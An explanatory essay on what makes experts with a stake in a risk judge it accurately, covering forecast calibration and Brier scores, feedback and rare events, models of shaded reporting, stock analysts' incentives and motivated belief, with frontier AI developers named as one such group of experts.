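# What distinguished historical cases where interested experts judged risk accurately

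## Interested experts and what it means to judge risk accurately

An interested expert is a person or organization that knows a lot about a risk and stands to gain or lose from what others believe about it. Societies rely on such experts for much of what they know about hazards. Drug companies usually pay for the trials of their own drugs, airliner manufacturers do much of the safety analysis, and insurers keep some of the longest records of house fires. Some interested experts have judged risk well, and the usual examples are weather forecasters and actuaries (the mathematicians who price insurance). Others got it badly wrong, or knew the risk and kept quiet, and the usual examples are leaded gasoline, asbestos, the painkiller Vioxx and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. What separated the two groups is now a practical question as well as a historical one, because many of the people who know most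 about the risks of artificial intelligence work for the companies that build it.

### The expert and the stake

An expert's stake is what they gain or lose by giving a particular estimate, and it has a direction and a size. A chemist at a solvent manufacturer who tests whether the solvent damages the liver has a stake toward reassurance, because a clean result keeps the product on sale. A contractor who clears houses of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements, has a stake toward alarm, because worried homeowners buy his service. Both may be honest and right.

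Medicine has a related idea, the conflict of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients or the soundness of research. A conflict exists whether or not it influences anyone's judgment, so calling an expert "interested" is not an accusation. Besides money, *Principles* lists professional advancement, recognition and favors to friends or colleagues as secondary interests. It explains that rules concentrate on money because money is easier to measure, not because it is more corrupting. It adds that even small gifts may influence decisions, and that people may not notice the influence on themselves.

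Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as domain-specific knowledge, acquired through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance. Reputation isn't enough, and they give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars but whose predictions bear no relation to events. Their definition is sensible for choosing an adviser but doesn't suit a historical comparison, because it would exclude anyone who judged a risk badly and make "experts judge accurately" true by definition. "Real knowledge" therefore has a weaker meaning here, access to the relevant facts and the training to read them, so that the cases can be used to examine whether good judgment followed.

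### Accuracy

Forecasters are calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the events happen, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Most people are not calibrated. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose it rains on three days in ten. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. An accurate judge must also tell high risks from low ones, which meteorologists discuss as resolution and discrimination. A forecaster can also do this to some extent while being poorly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts whose stated probabilities covered the whole scale,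 while the observed frequencies of rain ranged only from 7% to 50%. He concluded that the forecasts were related to the rain but that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, also gave forecasters the standard way of putting both qualities into one number. In its common modern form the Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it runs to 2 and gives exactly double.) Suppose an engineer states the chance that each of three pumps will fail within a year:

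| Pump | Stated probability of failure | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | failed | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| B | 30% | kept running | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| C | 20% | failed | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |

The average is 0.74 / 3, or about 0.247. Someone who knew nothing about pumps and said "50%" three times would have scored 0.25, so the one confident miss cancelled almost all the benefit of the two good forecasts.

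A score means little without a comparison of this kind. Brier scored ten actual forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. On the 0-to-1 scale, the forecaster averaged about 0.095, while saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.21. The difference measures how well the forecaster told rainy days from dry ones.

Suppose the engineer believes the probability is q and states p. With the squared score, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what she states, and it is zero when p = q, so she does best by stating what she believes. If the score were instead the plain distance between p and o, her expected score would be p + q − 2pq. If she believes 30%, that is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0, so she would do best by announcing that the pump cannot fail. A badly chosen scoring rule thus gives her a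 stake in misstating the risk, even if nobody intended it to. Brier knew this problem from the weather service, where forecasters could be tempted into "playing the system" and predicting something other than what they expected.

Two weaknesses of the score matter a good deal for the history of industrial risk. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, points out that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to score well without any skill, and that a single probability forecast is hard to verify. If a failure has a true chance of one in a thousand per year, an engineer who gives that figure has an expected score of 0.000999, while a colleague who calls the failure impossible has an expected score of 0.001. The difference is only 0.000001, so no one could distinguish the careful engineer from the reckless one from any realistic run of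 experience.

The companies in the best-known disasters also did not leave long series of stated probabilities to score. Accuracy in these cases has to mean, more roughly, that the expert's estimate of the hazard was close to what later and better evidence supports, allowing for the evidence available at the time. This looser standard is more vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome foreseeable once one knows it, and to selection bias, which arises when cases are chosen for study because of their outcomes.

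### Private judgment, public statement and action

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: consistency (it matches what the forecaster really thinks), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it helps somebody make a better decision). The same distinctions are useful for interested experts. Their private judgment is what they believe or record internally, their public statement is what they tell customers, regulators or the press, and their action is what they do about the risk, such as recalling a product, redesigning it or carrying on as before.

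We can usually judge a weather forecaster's accuracy only by the published forecast. But when a manufacturer's files have come out in court, we can score its internal memos and press releases separately, and the scores may differ.

Action is the hardest of these to interpret because it depends on consequences as well as beliefs. The working group gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a missed event are so serious that deliberate overforecasting may be justified despite the false alarms. Similarly, an airline that grounds its fleet over a 2% chance of a defect hasn't claimed that the defect is likely. A firm that keeps selling may think the hazard is unreal, think it is real but tolerable, or be counting on other people to bear it.

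Distinguishing what experts privately judge from what they publicly say reveals three kinds of failure. The first is honest error, in which the expert gets the risk wrong for reasons unrelated to the stake, such as thin data or misleading signs. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's own career. He assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. He had no evident reason to prefer a high rating to a low one. Data from the officer school showed that his assessments had negligible validity, but he still felt certain about each candidate.

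Motivated belief is sincere belief shifted toward what benefits the believer. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman whose company shows signs of failing. She maintains that things are picking up and even takes out a loan, which she would have less reason to do if she were merely lying to her creditors. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything else in such cases, including how to define them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023). Its entry *Self-Deception* divides the field into intentionalists, who hold that self-deception is typically intentional, and revisionists, who deny it. This dispute matters less for the study of risk than one might expect, because on either account the person's private judgment has shifted and the public statement matches it. "Motivated belief" is also the wider term. It covers the slight bias of a toxicologist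 who faces an ambiguous tissue slide and a product launch in the same month, which few people would call self-deception.

Concealment means withholding or misstating a risk that the expert privately judges to be real. The expert's judgment may be excellent, but the expert does not report it accurately to others.

The main reason to distinguish these failures is that they have different remedies. More data and quicker news of outcomes should reduce honest error, but they don't prevent concealment and only leave the concealer better informed. Experts with motivated beliefs may sincerely repeat them under oath, so someone without the same stake has to examine the evidence. To counter concealment, outsiders need access to the files, or experts need to face penalties for staying silent.

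The distinction also changes what the historical record is evidence for. A firm may judge a risk accurately in an internal memo and still mislead everyone outside it in a press release. That firm counts as a success if the question is whether people with a stake can see a danger, but as a failure if the question is whether the public can rely on what they announce. It is easy to confuse the two questions and answer the second with evidence about the first.

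These distinctions are less clear in real organizations. A firm's laboratory may have an alarming measurement while its sales staff sincerely believe the product is safe, so the firm misleads its customers although no salesman has lied. A firm may also avoid a test because it doesn't want the result, which leaves no memo to find. The National Academies committee thought that outsiders usually can't reliably infer even individuals' motives, and that people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore address circumstances rather than motives. Historians can sometimes infer motives more reliably because lawsuits and official inquiries have opened company files, but whether they can distinguish concealment from motivated belief depends on what those documents show.

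### The conditions and the cases

Six conditions might explain why some interested experts judge risk well and report what they conclude. Feedback means that experts learn how their judgments turned out, and *How generalizable is good judgment?* lists meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as experts who get it regularly and are well calibrated. Stakes may bias an estimate toward alarm or reassurance, and larger stakes presumably bias it more. Experts who bear the losses from their own errors, as an insurer does on an underpriced policy, lose money by believing something comfortable. Internal data are the measurements, trial results and test records held by the organization that creates the risk, which can therefore learn of a danger first and keep it secret. Independent verification is checking by people who have access to the evidence and whom the interested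 party does not choose or pay and cannot dismiss. A professional norm is an occupation's rule or duty, backed by some sanction, on how its members assess and report risk.

The cases vary widely in who did the judging and what they stood to lose.

| Who judged | What they had at stake | What they were judging |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Reputation; blame for missed storms and for false alarms | The chance of rain or storms in the coming hours and days |
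| Insurers and professional bettors | Their own money, on each policy or bet | How often people die and houses burn; who will win a race |
| General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and their joint company, Ethyl | Sales of leaded gasoline | Whether the lead would poison workers and the public |
| Asbestos manufacturers | Sales; compensation claims | Whether the dust caused lung disease and cancer |
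| Merck, the maker of Vioxx | Sales of a major painkiller | Whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks |
| Boeing | Orders and delivery dates for the 737 MAX; the cost of retraining pilots | Whether pilots could cope if new flight-control software misfired |
| Makers of drugs and other products under a safety alarm | Sales; lawsuits | Whether the feared harm was real, and how large |
| Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) and researchers on AI risk | Revenue, research funding, careers and standing | How likely AI is to do serious harm |

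"AI risk" in the last row covers deliberate misuse, accidents caused by autonomous systems, and loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior.

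## How fast feedback in regular conditions trains accurate judgment

Feedback comes first among the six conditions because experts who never learn how their judgments turned out are unlikely to become accurate, however much they have at stake. The standard account of how feedback trains judgment comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who expected to disagree. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who decide well under pressure, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had run experiments in which people's intuitions were often wrong. They found that they largely agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition.

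### From sign to skill

One of their examples is a group of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell which infants were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified a range of signs they had relied on, some new to the nursing and medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

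The learning behind such a skill has four steps. A nurse sees a valid sign, meaning one that tends to precede infection. She judges that the baby is getting sick. She learns from the blood test whether she was right, and gives the sign more or less weight with the next baby. After enough rounds she recognizes the pattern at once, as she would notice that a friend looks tired.

Kahneman and Klein give two necessary conditions for learning to judge accurately. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid signs, and the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Stock traders lack the first condition. They get feedback by the minute, but any public information that predicted a share price would already be reflected in it, so they have almost nothing to learn. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpectedly damaged heat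 shielding may lack only the second, because the signs of danger are valid but they have never had a chance to learn them. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players don't know the next card, but skilled ones still get better at finding favorable bets.

Experts can't tell from their own confidence whether they have met these conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same, and confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. A plant engineer who reads five reassuring reports about a valve, all based on the same test, will probably feel surer than after reading one, although he has learned nothing more. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking instead at the environment and at the judge's history of learning in it. Outsiders can examine both without guessing at the expert's motives, which is useful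 when the expert has a stake.

Experts may also carry confidence from tasks they have mastered into tasks they haven't. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. Auditors, for example, may be expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable (money that customers owe a firm) but do much worse with indications of fraud. Feedback would explain the difference, since auditors learn of an unpaid invoice fairly soon but may never learn of a successful fraud. The evidence for this example is thin, because Kahneman and Klein cite only a colleague's personal communication. But Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, also suggested that task-specific knowledge may help experienced auditors more with some components of a judgment than with others. Similarly, weather forecasters are better at routine temperature and rain forecasts than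 at hail. An engineer's long record of diagnosing everyday faults may therefore be weak evidence that she can accurately estimate the chance of an explosion.

### Which occupations develop expertise

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why two groups of researchers had reached different conclusions about experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on static fields such as physics. He thought the disagreement came from this difference in tasks. His review of the evidence sorted occupations as follows:

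| Performance of experienced practitioners | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
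| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau listed insurance analysts among the experts who perform well, although their employers stand to gain or lose money on their estimates, so a financial interest doesn't rule out expertise. He associated good performance with predictable outcomes, repetitive tasks and available feedback, among other features. He also included an expectation of some errors, which is a problem for safety work. Where one error can kill, people arrange the work so that errors are rare, and they then have few to learn from. Because these features tend to occur together, his lists can't show how much each contributes.

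Feedback can also train people to be wrong. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments "wicked" when wrong intuitions are likely to develop in them. His example, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease to the patients he suspected of having it. He had plenty of practice and his predictions kept coming true, which presumably made him more confident each time.

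Larrick and Feiler use "wicked" more broadly, for feedback that is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. They also describe a less dramatic problem, in which part of the outcome stays hidden. A shop manager with unsold stock knows exactly how far she overestimated demand, but if she sells out, she knows only that demand was higher than her order. Because such managers can't see the full size of these errors, they come to underestimate average demand, even when they have training in supply management and incentives to be accurate.

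### Forecasters, physicians and political experts

The US National Weather Service began including the probability of rain in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler reviewed results from operational and experimental programs and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

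The 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated in 1950 were much worse calibrated, although 85 is too few to show much about a whole profession. Practice at stating a probability and then seeing the outcome is a more plausible explanation for the improvement than better instruments and computer models, which wouldn't explain it by themselves because calibration doesn't require good information.

Forecasters can discover a bias quickly. Suppose a forecaster says "90%" when she should say "70%". In twenty such forecasts, she will miss about six times. A calibrated forecaster would miss about twice, and would have only about a 1% chance of missing six or more. The biased forecaster can therefore notice the problem within months if she checks. Larrick and Feiler think professionalism and accountability lead most forecasters to check, though commercial forecasters may have other reasons to distort the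 chance of rain they report.

Accuracy seems to depend less on individual talent than on the task. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) analyzed forecasts of temperature and precipitation and found much greater differences between tasks than between forecasters. The predictability of the task was an excellent indicator of forecast accuracy.

Physicians have judged probabilities less well. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, studied physicians as they treated possible pneumonia patients at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to differences in how well symptoms predicted the disease, and they appeared to use base rates (how common pneumonia was among such patients) correctly.

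Incomplete feedback may be part of the reason. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found that physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it. The physicians preferred the signs associated with pneumonia among the patients they X-rayed, even though these predicted it less accurately than the signs associated with all pneumonia cases. A patient with unusual signs got no X-ray, so the physician never learned that those signs mattered. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out whether it rained even if she said it wouldn't.

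This comparison isn't a controlled experiment. A missed pneumonia can be far worse than an unnecessary X-ray, so caution may have pushed the physicians' estimates up. Physicians also don't normally write down probabilities and have them scored. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that most of the physicians acted as though a patient had the disease once its probability passed some threshold, but that their thresholds were quite different.

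The psychologist Philip Tetlock found even less benefit from experience in his long study of political and economic forecasting. As Kahneman and Klein summarize it, highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts of political events. Larrick and Feiler call political pundits marginally better than novices. Kahneman and Klein attribute the experts' poor results to the task, because they think large-scale history is too complex to forecast. They argue that no one could have foreseen the 20th century, since it would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

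Later forecasting tournaments qualify this result. In one geopolitical tournament, thousands of forecasters predicted the outcomes of hundreds of events over three years. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. They were overconfident by only about 3% overall, and by more on their most confident forecasts. So people can be well calibrated about politics when the questions are precise and resolve soon. But researchers can score only questions that resolve during a tournament, so these results do little to challenge Tetlock's finding about long-range forecasts. The organizers also trained forecasters and structured the questions to improve the results, so one can't credit feedback alone for the accuracy.

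### Rare events, latency and near misses

An engineer whose job is to prevent explosions hopes never to see one, and then has to decide how much a clean record proves. Suppose n trials (flights, doses of a drug, years of running a plant) pass without an accident, and that each has the same unknown probability p of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance to 5%:

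(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on an event's probability after n trials without it, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 100 such trials, the rule gives 3%, and the exact answer is 2.95%.

To rule out a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, the engineer needs 3/n to be no more than 0.0001, which takes about 30,000 accident-free plant-years. A company with 100 plants would have to run them for 300 years. One accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 plant-years.

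No one's career is nearly long enough to learn the rate of such rare accidents from experience. Suppose an expert oversees 20 plants for 30 years, or 600 plant-years. If the true rate is 1 accident in 10,000 plant-years, she has a 94% chance of never seeing one. If it is 1 in 1,000, she still has a 55% chance. Good and bad judges of this risk will therefore often retire without having seen an accident, and the bad ones may well take that as proof of their skill.

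The rule also understates risk if its assumptions fail. A thousand machines running the same software share its flaws, so they aren't a thousand independent trials. If operators start running the machines harder, their past record no longer measures the risk.

Latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm, makes clean records even less informative. Suppose a solvent causes a disease that never appears until 20 years after first exposure. A company doctor follows 2,000 newly hired workers for 10 years and finds no cases. The disease couldn't have appeared in that time, so the relevant n for the rule of three is zero. Counting all 20,000 person-years would wrongly put the upper bound at 1.5 cases per 10,000 workers a year.

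Meanwhile, if the company hires another 150 workers a year, about 5,000 people, including the first 2,000, will have breathed the vapor before the first case can appear. The doctor who declared the solvent safe may have retired by then, so someone else gets the feedback. The feedback is also hard to interpret, because the patient may have smoked or worked with other chemicals. And if sick workers leave, a doctor who examines only current employees will miss them, much as the clinic physicians missed the pneumonias they never X-rayed.

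Near misses, in which a dangerous sequence begins but stops before causing harm, can supply some of the missing feedback on accidents. Suppose a plant explodes only if its pressure control fails and its relief valve then sticks. If the control fails once in 100 plant-years and the valve sticks one time in 100, explosions occur on average once in 10,000 plant-years. In her 600 plant-years, the engineer should expect about six control failures and, very probably, no explosion.

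From those six incidents, she has learned that the plant depends on its last safeguard about once every 100 years of operation, much more often than she would guess from a record of no explosions. She has learned very little about the valve, even though it worked every time, because six successes out of six are compatible, at the same 95% level, with a valve that sticks more than a third of the time.

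But she can test the valve. About 300 tests without a failure would put an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. Multiplying that by a control-failure rate of 1 in 100 gives roughly 1 in 10,000. Establishing that level by waiting for explosions would have taken 30,000 plant-years.

### Whether analysis can replace experience

The valve tests illustrate a serious objection to putting so much weight on feedback, which is that experts can estimate the risk of a disaster without living through one. They can divide a rare event into common parts, test the parts and calculate the risk. They can also learn from other people's experience. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students study treatments based on thousands of past studies before they see patients, and that trainee pilots practice in simulators without the consequences of real mistakes.

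Formal models often beat unaided judgment. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with mechanical ones, such as those produced by statistical formulas. The mechanical judgments were better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were better in 8. Much of the mechanical advantage came from consistency, because a formula always gives the same answer when given the same information.

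But someone has to build the formula from outcomes. Kahneman and Klein's requirements include a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Lenders can meet them because defaults are numerous, even though they are a small share of loans, and algorithms have largely replaced the judgment of loan officers. Actuaries similarly have many deaths to work from. The designers of a new reactor or a new drug have no such record of past disasters, so a statistical model can't make up for the shortage of feedback.

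Calculating a system's risk from its parts avoids this problem but requires knowing how the parts combine. The engineer could multiply her two failure rates only because she assumed the failures were independent. If skipped maintenance disables both the control and the valve once in 1,000 plant-years, the explosion rate is at least ten times what she calculated, and separate tests of well-maintained parts won't reveal the higher rate.

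Larrick and Feiler describe a mistake of this kind in finance. Analysts widely adopted a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate how the risks of different investments were correlated. It was elegant and easy to use, but too simple to capture how mortgage failures could spread as house prices fell, dragging down a whole segment of the market.

Analysis can therefore replace much experience where experts can test the parts of a system and have evidence about how they interact. But experts must still decide which failures to include and whether to treat them as independent, and they rarely get prompt feedback on those decisions. An expert with a stake in the answer could make decisions that favor his interests for years before any outcome showed they were wrong.

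## How the direction and size of the stakes bend judgment

A stake can change what experts report, what they believe, or both. The effect on reports is easier to analyze, because an expert who already knows the risk only has to decide what to say about it.

### A model of shaded reports

The model below is an illustration, with invented numbers. An engineer at a pump manufacturer believes that a new pump has a probability p of failing dangerously, and she reports r to customers. Admitting risk costs her b·r, because higher reported figures lose sales. With probability v, someone checks her report against her own records and she pays a penalty of k(r − p)², so large misstatements cost her far more than small ones. Her expected cost is

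b·r + vk(r − p)²

The slope of this cost as r changes is b + 2vk(r − p). Setting the slope to zero gives the cheapest report:

r = p − b/(2kv)

Suppose she believes the risk is 0.30, with b = 0.1 and k = 1.

| Chance of a check (v) | Amount she takes off | What she reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

If the chance of a check is below one in six, the formula gives a negative number, so she reports zero. Even when a check is certain, she shades her report a little, because a small departure from the truth carries almost no penalty.

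Halving the chance of a check has the same effect as doubling the stake. So we can't infer much from the size of a stake alone, and a fortune under constant scrutiny may distort a report less than a modest bonus that nobody looks into. Events can also provide the check. If the expert pays a penalty of k(r − o)² once the outcome o is known (1 for a failure, 0 for none), her best report r is the same, for the same reason that honesty is the best policy under the Brier score. But if the risk is a disease that appears after 20 years, she will probably never have to pay.

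Customers who know b, k and v can undo the shading. With v = 0.2, they add 0.25 to her report. This fails only when she reports zero, because every belief from 0 to 0.25 produces that report. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyzes a fuller model in which listeners expect exaggeration and correct for it. Senders exaggerate anyway, because listeners would also mark down an honest figure. As in the pump example, listeners can't decode the most extreme claims.

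If nobody ever checks, the engineer reports zero whatever she believes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied this situation, now known as cheap talk, in which lying carries no direct penalty. They showed that if the two sides' interests are close enough, the expert can still convey some information, but in effect only the range in which the truth lies.

Suppose every risk between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the public wants to act on the true figure, and the manufacturer wants it to act on a figure 0.1 lower. If the public believed exact numbers, the manufacturer would subtract 0.1 from each one. He can be truthful if he uses only two words, with "low" covering everything up to 0.7 and "high" everything above it. The public then acts on the average of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. When the true risk is 0.7, the manufacturer wants the public to act on 0.6,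 which is equally far from both averages, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. Below 0.7 he prefers "low" and above it "high", so he has no reason to lie. But "low" covers 70% of the scale, and with any finer division he would sometimes have a reason to lie. If he wants the public to act on a figure 0.25 or more below the true one, even the two words carry no information.

### Rain forecasts and stock analysts

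Commercial weather forecasters know their subject and get quick feedback, but they may have an incentive to exaggerate risk. Viewers are more forgiving when predicted rain doesn't come than when they get soaked without warning, so a company that depends on its audience could gain by overstating small chances of rain.

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts from The Weather Channel's website with rain records at 42 US locations over 14 months. Most same-day forecasts of 40% or more were well calibrated. But when the company gave a 20% chance of rain that day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts were about 5 percentage points too high on average, and nearly 9 points in the warmer half of the year.

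Bickel and Kim suggest that this came from the company's forecasting software rather than its stake. The company's forecasters didn't set probabilities directly. They changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the numbers to fit. The software seemed to treat all probabilities below 30% as nearly equivalent, because they all counted as dry. Forecasts for eight days ahead, which people rarely changed, were also about 5 points too high.

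Both explanations predict inflated low probabilities, so this pattern can't show which is right. Both may be true, since a company has little reason to quickly fix an error that its viewers don't mind. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, later examined almost 13 million forecasts from The Weather Channel, a second company called CustomWeather and the National Weather Service. CustomWeather was more skillful than The Weather Channel at one to six days ahead, so selling forecasts doesn't have to make them worse. The Weather Service had no viewers to please, but it was also biased, understating the chance of rain three days ahead by about 6 points.

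The evidence that stakes matter is better for stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and usually have a stake in good news. Their employers, the brokerage houses, earn money by trading those companies' shares and by underwriting them (selling new shares to investors). Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003) tracked the forecasts and job moves of about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000. The most accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to one of the ten most prestigious houses. But among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Fewer than 3% of experienced analysts at lesser houses moved up in a given year, so the 90% increase amounted to only about 2.5 percentage points.

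The brokerage houses thus rewarded both accuracy and optimism, much as the engineer is penalized for misstating a risk but also loses by being candid about it. For shares that an analyst's own house had underwritten, inaccuracy hurt the analyst's career less and optimism helped it more, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

These results don't prove that any analyst knowingly biased a forecast, because a firm that hires and promotes sincere optimists will publish optimistic forecasts without anyone changing his mind. Hong and Kubik recount that after Jonathan Cohen, a cautious technology analyst, left Merrill Lynch, the firm hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow managements' rosy projections. Blodget may have believed those projections. A stake can therefore distort an organization's judgment through hiring and promotion alone.

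The same stake can bias judgment in opposite directions within a year. *Career concerns of banking analysts* examined analysts who forecast the earnings of banks that might later employ them. Their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic. The late pessimism presumably helped the banks too, because a bank looks good when it beats a low forecast. The same analysts didn't show this pattern for banks that were unlikely to hire them, so misjudgment is a poor explanation. The more biased analysts were also more likely to move to a more reputable bank.

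Analysts have stakes besides jobs with banks. Ke and Yu (2006) concluded that analysts used biased forecasts to get better access to managers' private information, whether or not their firm did investment banking. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Beginners therefore have a stake in agreeing with everyone else, which makes a consensus among them weaker evidence than it looks.

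### Sincere distortion

The model assumes the pump engineer always knows the true p, so it leaves out motivated belief. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 0.40, but she wants the pump to be safe and has sincerely come to believe it is 0.30. Heavier penalties and more frequent checks will push her report toward 0.30 but no higher, because she thinks 0.30 is the true risk.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can ignore a stake when they are paid to do so. Volunteers in groups of four played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and bargained over the price of a company. Each agent first gave public advice and then a valuation that only the experimenter would see. A panel of accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned a $3 bonus if their private valuation was within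 $3 million of the panel's. The sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

Some agents earned a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains and some could win future business from the client. How agents were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations, but which side they were on had a large one. There were only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay, too few to conclude that the size of a stake doesn't matter. Still, the flat-fee agents had nothing to gain from a slanted private figure. Agents also underestimated their own bias. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the panel's.

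A $3 bonus is a weak incentive, and most of these volunteers had no training in valuing companies. Moore and colleagues also gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms a set of difficult accounting problems. The auditors approved the company's accounts 29% of the time when they imagined working for the company and 21% when they imagined working for an outside investor. The gap is modest, but a line in the instructions was enough to produce it. The experiment didn't distinguish what the auditors believed from what they were willing to sign.

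*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) partly answers the objection about small payments. It studied international debating competitions, which assign experienced debaters a side at random. The debaters shifted their factual beliefs toward the side they had to argue. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy didn't remove it. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the debaters had chosen the side they already believed.

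Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, traced self-serving bias in negotiators to selective evaluation of information. If the same happens in industry, a company toxicologist's judgment is biased while she reads the slides, before anyone asks her to report anything.

### Stakes toward alarm and the year 2000

The same arithmetic applies to experts who earn more the higher the risk they report. The sign of b changes, and the formula becomes r = p + b/(2kv). With the earlier numbers and a one-in-five chance of a check, a consultant who believes the risk is 0.30 reports 0.55.

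The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the standard example. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could interpret 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the fault, and much of the money went to contractors and software firms that had been warning about it. On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong.

The quiet morning was poor evidence of whether the contractors had exaggerated, though many people concluded that they had. It would have been just as quiet if the danger had been real and programmers had repaired it in time. Repair also protects the dishonest contractor by removing the failures that could have exposed him. In the model, v is close to zero for anyone who sells a remedy that customers apply everywhere.

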